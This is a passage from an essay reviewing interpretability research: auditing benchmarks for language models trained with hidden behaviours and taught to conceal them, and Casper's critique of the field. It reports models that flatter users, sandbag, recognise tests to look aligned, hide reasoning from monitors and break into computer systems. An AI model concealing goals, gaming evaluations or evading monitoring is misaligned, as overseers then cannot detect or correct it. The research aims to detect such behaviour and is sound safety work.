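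Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used such an agent to compare 13 sets of tools. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to reveal it. The agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and set of tools.

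With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using many varied openings written by a helper model. Two other black-box tools that also used a helper model reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

Internal tools helped only on some models. On the easiest kind, which had learned from documents and had milder training against disclosure, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with tougher training against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models produced false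 admissions of faults that misled the agent.

Some tools helped in individual cases. The agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

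The same black-box techniques were no better than chat when the agent had to use them without a helper model, so much of the gain came from the helper's support. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had the right evidence but still guessed wrong. These results therefore don't establish that a model's outputs contain more evidence than its activations. AuditBench measures how well tools work in the form an auditor would receive them, which is what an engineer wants to know, though a scientist might hope to learn more.

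A tool can also seem to help when asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *Pando* around this problem. They trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to confidently describe a false rule. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict the rest.

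Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the record of questions and answers, V is the model's own explanation, and W is the tool's output. Acc is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's answer Y to a new input X from the information in brackets. I measures how much the tool reveals about Y beyond everything else the auditor has. If I is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

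In the experiments, when models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The gradients tended to track which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were present.

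Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviours that nobody had planted. One model misread the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, so the original names had evidently caused the mistake. An agent then had to predict, for many such cases, whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

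Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that translates activations into ordinary language all failed to improve on reading the transcript, although similar tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The result held for auditing agents from three companies, so a weak auditor probably does not explain it. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The translation tool's output stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it did.

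Karvonen and colleagues tested prediction and allowed only tools that read activations. A tool that altered activations might have done better, but using it could also have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. The finding therefore counts against reading activations to learn causes, but the test did not cover ablation or other interventions.

The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the test's results. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 models with planted biases. Its success without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's outputs mentioned its own bias. A benchmark full of models that often disclose their biases will make black-box auditing look more effective than it would be on a model that doesn't.

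Across these studies, simple black-box tools generally match or beat internal ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, also reports that current internal tools have not clearly helped AI auditors, but it cites Karvonen and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. In a 2025 audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, however, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

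### Does the field produce useful tools?

"Toward Transparent AI" concluded that interpretability research had produced few tools and insights that were useful in the real world, and that engineers rarely used them. It acknowledged that a number of techniques had proved useful for debugging. Everyday use seems to have changed little since then. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) still describes adoption as rare, especially where simpler alternatives exist, and notes that most methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations.

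Christopher Potts thinks this kind of criticism is unfair. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a record-setting image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another family of language models.

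These are real successes, and they count against the claim that the field has produced nothing. But Potts also includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error, so the field's record looks better than it would under a strict count of inner methods. Most of the examples also concern stronger models, whereas "Toward Transparent AI" calls for tools that find and repair faults.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed them with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, this work did not involve identifying any circuit or set of weights. In August 2025 Potts could not cite a case where interpretability had improved safety. If responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial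 testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests no longer work.

A good candidate for a success story appeared within months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

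In the survey's terms, this was a useful edit to a network, and it exposed a fault in a safety test that was not visible from the score. The 8 per cent figure calls for some caution because the honesty intervention in AuditBench made models admit to faults they did not have. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would show how much of the change comes simply from disturbing the model.

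In a similar report from 2026, the newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which a tool that translates activations into language revealed that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from this type of tool, but they had used it on a different problem. Such tools seem better suited to showing what a model's activations contain, such as whether it represents its situation as a test, than to finding the cause of a mistake.

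Two leading industrial teams have moved towards the survey's position. Nanda and colleagues announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. A year later, Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

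Lindsey's main reasons concern the models' recent abilities and behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Models have also broken into real computer systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Lindsey reports that the team has put significant work into these investigations.

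This evidence supports the need for internal tools in safety work more strongly than it shows that the tools are good enough. The survey's verdict now looks too harsh for audits at the leading laboratories, where internal methods have answered some questions that studying behaviour alone did not. The verdict still holds for the harder job of finding an unknown flaw, where benchmarks show small or unreliable gains. If models reveal less of their reasoning, internal tools will compare better with black-box tools even without improving. But the models in *Pando* that gave no explanation or a false one already did not reveal their reasoning, and the best internal tools added only 3 to 5 points on those models.

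## How the survey's conclusions carried over into the sequence

The survey's harsh verdict on the field was added in a later revision. In July 2022, Räuker and colleagues listed six desiderata and asked for more work on diagnostics, benchmarking and robustness. In September they dropped the list, but the abstract was still mild. The version of 27 December has a new abstract that calls the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive", and it is the first version to close with a call for "a paradigm shift toward engineering".

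The recommendations changed much less than the verdict. The December abstract recommends diagnostics, debugging, adversaries and benchmarking, which is close to the July list, and says the tools should serve engineers. Even this version is partly positive, describing the field as maturing shortly before calling for a paradigm shift. Its main criticism is that the field lacks direction, because researchers have conflicting aims and seldom connect a method to an application.

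Casper began the sequence 44 days later. He presents its opinions as his alone, but he and his three coauthors had already published the central one. The conference paper can be hard to find under its usual name. The bibliography of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) gives the title as "SoK: Toward transparent AI" (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge") and lists Casper as first author.

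### Where each conclusion went

Most of the survey's conclusions reappear in *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence*, often in a stronger form.

| Conclusion in the December 2022 version | Where it reappears | What Casper did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat explanations as hypotheses and test them on useful tasks | EIS III, VI | Made it the central complaint |
| Stop cherry-picking | EIS III, VI | Applied it to particular papers |
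| Methods should scale to large models | EIS III, VI | Kept it |
| Use human labour efficiently | EIS III, VI | Called for automation |
| Combine tools | EIS III, XI | Kept it |
| Interpretability and adversarial robustness are linked | EIS IX | Extended it to deception |
| Continual learning, modularity, compression and the visual system are related to interpretability | EIS X | Kept it |
| Many neurons and weights are frivolous | EIS V | Extended it to circuits |
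| Polysemanticity is a special case of entanglement | EIS V | Accused safety researchers of repeating older work |
| Look inside models for deception and hidden knowledge | EIS VIII | Compared it to finding trojans |
| Avoid speeding up risky capabilities | No post of its own | Discussed it in a comment on EIS I |

The demand about human labour changed the most. Räuker and colleagues wanted people to screen interpretations instead of generating them. In EIS III Casper suggested that people might not be needed at all, and in EIS VI he argued that the only mechanistic interpretability work safety researchers should prioritise was automating hypothesis generation.

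One reader thought this was too strict, given how useful human thought is, and proposed that human labour should grow much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. Under that rule, if a network grew from a billion weights to a trillion, the labour would rise from about 30 units to about 40, whereas labour proportional to size would rise a thousandfold. The reader's standard seems better because it rules out the years of expert effort that Casper objects to but still lets people check what the automated tools produce.

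The sequence also made the survey's warning about frivolous parts more specific. Casper pointed out that a circuit may perform a task in isolation but not inside the network. He cited Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, who in 2020 "trained" networks only by deleting the weights that didn't help with a task. If deletion alone can produce a working circuit, finding one is weak evidence that the original network relied on it.

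This matters for causal scrubbing, a Redwood Research method that tests an explanation by replacing the activity the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. A reader of EIS III recommended the method as a test that does not rely on intuition. Casper agreed that it was highly valuable but warned that its users needed to know about frivolous circuits and the research on network compression.

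### Links with adversarial robustness and other fields

Räuker and colleagues describe four links between interpretability and adversarial robustness. Networks that are easier to interpret tend to be harder to fool, and the reverse also holds. Interpretability tools can help people design attacks, and people can learn about a network from a successful attack.

Filan gave a good example of an attack that helps explain the system it targets. Researchers at the safety organisation FAR trained a program to beat the best Go-playing systems. The program was generally so weak that a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent human player could study its games and copy the winning strategy, which suggests that the attack had exposed a weakness people could understand.

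In the sequence, Casper treated the first two links as one and added another. He argued that mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training are uniquely equipped to deal with deceptive alignment. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a network's internal activations and train it to behave well anyway. This may let them provoke bad behaviour without finding the input that would trigger it. The survey mentions a similar idea in a single sentence, but EIS XI lists latent adversarial training among the most important and neglected directions for research.

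EIS IX also draws a less welcome lesson from adversarial examples. Attackers can fool an image classifier by adding a faint pattern that people see as coloured noise. In a 2019 experiment that Casper described to Filan, researchers added such patterns to images to make a network mistake them for another class. They then labelled each image as that other class, so nearly all of the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these images did reasonably well on ordinary images it had never seen, so the patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

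Casper concluded that people may never fully understand networks that use such patterns. Filan objected that a pattern in mathematics can look random until somebody finds a proof that explains it, and that the same might happen here. Casper agreed that it might, but thought it would probably require describing networks in different basic terms. The experiment is therefore evidence against methods that rely on people recognising what they see, but much weaker evidence against the idea that networks can be understood at all.

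In EIS IX, Casper rated the relabelling experiment as strong evidence that adversarial examples exploit useful features. He called the evidence from three other sources inconclusive: the link between robustness and interpretability, the way attacks transfer between models, and the effect of adversarial training on performance.

The links with other fields are looser. Continual learning makes weights and neurons specialise, so an interpreter can treat each one as belonging partly to several modules. A set of redundant neurons also forms a kind of module, which connects modularity with compression. Some researchers have used interpretability measures to decide which neurons to remove when compressing a network. Networks that imitate features of the human visual system tend to be more robust. EIS X presents these connections as a possible source of new methods, but Räuker and colleagues found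 little work that combined the fields, so combining them remains mostly a proposal.

### What the sequence added

EIS II tells a parable about two researchers who try to understand and fix an image classifier with racial biases. Its moral is that engineers should not favour a difficult or interesting method over an easy one that works. Casper then argues that "interpretability" is not a very useful term for an engineer, because interpretability tools are interchangeable with any others that help people describe, evaluate or debug a model.

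This departs from the survey, which credits interpretability with a "unique ability" to let people search a model for flaws without deciding in advance what to look for. Casper's position in his later interview with Filan lies between the two. He does not consider interpretability unique as a way to evaluate or edit models in general, but he counts it among a few approaches that could reveal dangerous behaviour on very unusual inputs.

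If the tools are interchangeable, researchers should hold them all to the same standard. EIS VI applies this to circuits. It lists several engineering feats that researchers had already achieved by other means and asks how shocked readers would be to hear that someone had achieved them by studying circuits. Readers who would be shocked have been expecting less of circuits than of other methods.

EIS V criticises the AI safety community for its isolation. According to Casper, the community had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. Its members studied "superposition" while other researchers studied much the same problem as "disentanglement", and their attempts to extract a model's hidden knowledge risked repeating earlier work on probing. Recovering a network's algorithm also resembles translating between programming languages, or writing a program from examples of what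 it should do. Computer scientists have found both tasks hard, which is a reason to doubt that the approach will scale.

The survey contains an early form of this argument, since it treats polysemantic neurons as a special case of entanglement. But two groups can work on the same problem and still learn different things. The argument is strongest where safety researchers could have used an existing method or avoided a known mistake, and weaker where they only used a different name for the same idea.

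The criticism of mechanistic interpretability in EIS VI is harsher. Casper complained that researchers studied toy tasks that a simple program can solve, and did not explain why they chose those tasks. They might have tried many tasks and reported the ones that worked. Developers use neural networks for problems that nobody can program by hand, so the dangerous mechanisms in an advanced system are unlikely to be simple. A researcher who already knows a good algorithm for the task also avoids the hardest part of the work, coming up with a hypothesis.

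Despite his criticism, Casper thought that the work of Nick Cammarata and colleagues on curve detectors, and that of Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small network, left little doubt about how the networks operated. Small cases also let researchers check whether a method reaches the right answer, a benefit that the criticism understates. Casper's own trojan benchmark is artificial for the same reason, although the people using the tools did not choose the problem or know its solution.

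Räuker and colleagues were concerned about deceptive systems, which give false information even though they could give the truth. They thought inner methods might help, but expected it to be hard to translate a model's concepts into human ones. EIS VIII compares deception to trojans, as Casper later did again when speaking to Filan, and adds that the bad behaviour probably involves a substantial part of the network.

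The comparison is useful because researchers can plant trojans to practise on but have few natural cases of deception to study. Casper called the two tasks very similar but not entirely equivalent. One difference is that a planted trigger is usually a fixed pattern, such as a sticker in a photograph, whereas a deceptive model might respond to something as abstract as a belief that nobody is watching. A tool that fails to find stickers is unlikely to find such a trigger, but success with stickers is much weaker evidence that it would.

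### The evidence for the verdict

To show how badly researchers evaluate their methods, Casper searched the titles of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for the word "interpretability". He found four papers and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. One described its results as "obviously better" than the alternatives.

Choosing papers by a fixed rule was a sensible precaution against cherry-picking, but four is a very small sample. If 47 per cent of all such papers were badly evaluated, four chosen at random would all be badly evaluated about 5 per cent of the time. The sample is therefore consistent with a field in which about half of the papers are well evaluated. The rule also excluded every paper without the chosen word in its title, and Casper was the only judge.

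EIS III also describes a growing consensus that the research is not very productive, and offers a reading list as evidence. But Casper chose the works because they were critical, and he is an author of two of them. The sequence also cites the survey for several of its main criticisms, so the two are not independent assessments. To his credit, Casper also criticised his own work, admitting that he and his colleagues had once judged groups of neurons only by proxy measures.

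### Objections and replies

In the comments on EIS I, Ryan Greenblatt suggested several reasons why useful tools might not exist yet. Researchers might have a clear plan in which the tools come later. That would not worry Greenblatt much, because the plan would justify the delay and make it obvious if the work went off course. Or they might have only a rough intuition that the work will pay off, which Greenblatt thought was very common. Such work could still be a good bet, but it is hard to tell whether it is going well.

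Casper found the idea of a clear plan plausible but knew of nobody who had set one out in detail. Greenblatt offered the Alignment Research Center as an example but conceded that it had published too little about its plans. Nanda defended Anthropic's work on superposition as an important step towards understanding circuits in language models. According to another comment, superposition almost entirely prevented researchers from using the standard approach of treating features as directions.

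This is a good answer to the demand for immediate results, though it depends on the later steps following. In an interview with Wiblin (2025), Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models fully and regarded mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. Wiblin summarizes this as a move from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". Nanda's newer view is close to Casper's position in EIS II.

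Casper gave Filan three reasons for stressing engineering. Powerful AI might arrive soon, and people would then need working tools quickly. Safety researchers were putting most of their effort into basic understanding, and Casper wanted a better balance, without giving up exploratory work. Applications also show more clearly whether a field is making progress.

The argument about balance is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved towards practical work. The argument about progress holds up best, since it does not depend on when powerful AI arrives or on what other researchers are doing. It also addresses Greenblatt's worry about work based on a rough intuition.

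A narrower dispute concerned feature visualisation, the use of feature synthesis to show what a neuron responds to. In EIS VI, Casper criticised a well-known 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues for checking synthesised images against examples from a dataset, and asked why researchers shouldn't just use the examples. A reader replied that the article already contained an answer. It showed neurons whose top dataset examples were similar but whose synthesised images differed, apparently because each neuron responded to a particular aspect of the pictures. Casper accepted that synthesis could add to what the examples show, but still thought testing it on real tasks would have made a much stronger case.

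### Casper's later assessments

Casper planned twelve parts for the sequence but kept adding to it. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, the method that had grown out of the work on superposition. The paper came out later that month, and he responded the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). He praised its "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it had fallen short of his expectations. He was also beginning to worry that safety washing (work that makes a company look safer than it is) might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work.

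Casper wrote his predictions down before reading the paper, so he could not adjust his standards afterward, which makes his disappointment more credible. But his disappointment is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, since sincere research also falls short of expectations. One reader replied to Casper (2024) that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, whereas only Anthropic could test the method at such a scale. This reader would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluating the method within a year. Another commenter found the work useful but thought that people systematically overrated the team's results, a bad sign in a field that is supposed to detect subtle failures.

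Casper continued to cooperate with the people he criticised. He co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Nanda and several researchers from Anthropic, including Jack Lindsey.

In a later addition to the sequence, Casper set out a scale for judging interpretability research. He ranked demonstrations on toy or hand-picked problems below useful engineering, which requires convincing evidence that an interpretability tool does a job better than other techniques. He saw solid recent demonstrations and at least one example that just qualified as useful engineering. This is a little more favourable than his view in 2023, when he told Filan that the field was not reliably producing tools for finding and fixing faults.

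The top level of the scale is a net benefit to safety, which means that a tool reduces risks more than it helps developers build more capable systems. Casper thought that no work had reached this level, and he wrote that unless some does, the field will have been "at best, a big waste" for safety. This standard includes the survey's warning about capabilities, which had no post of its own among the original twelve.
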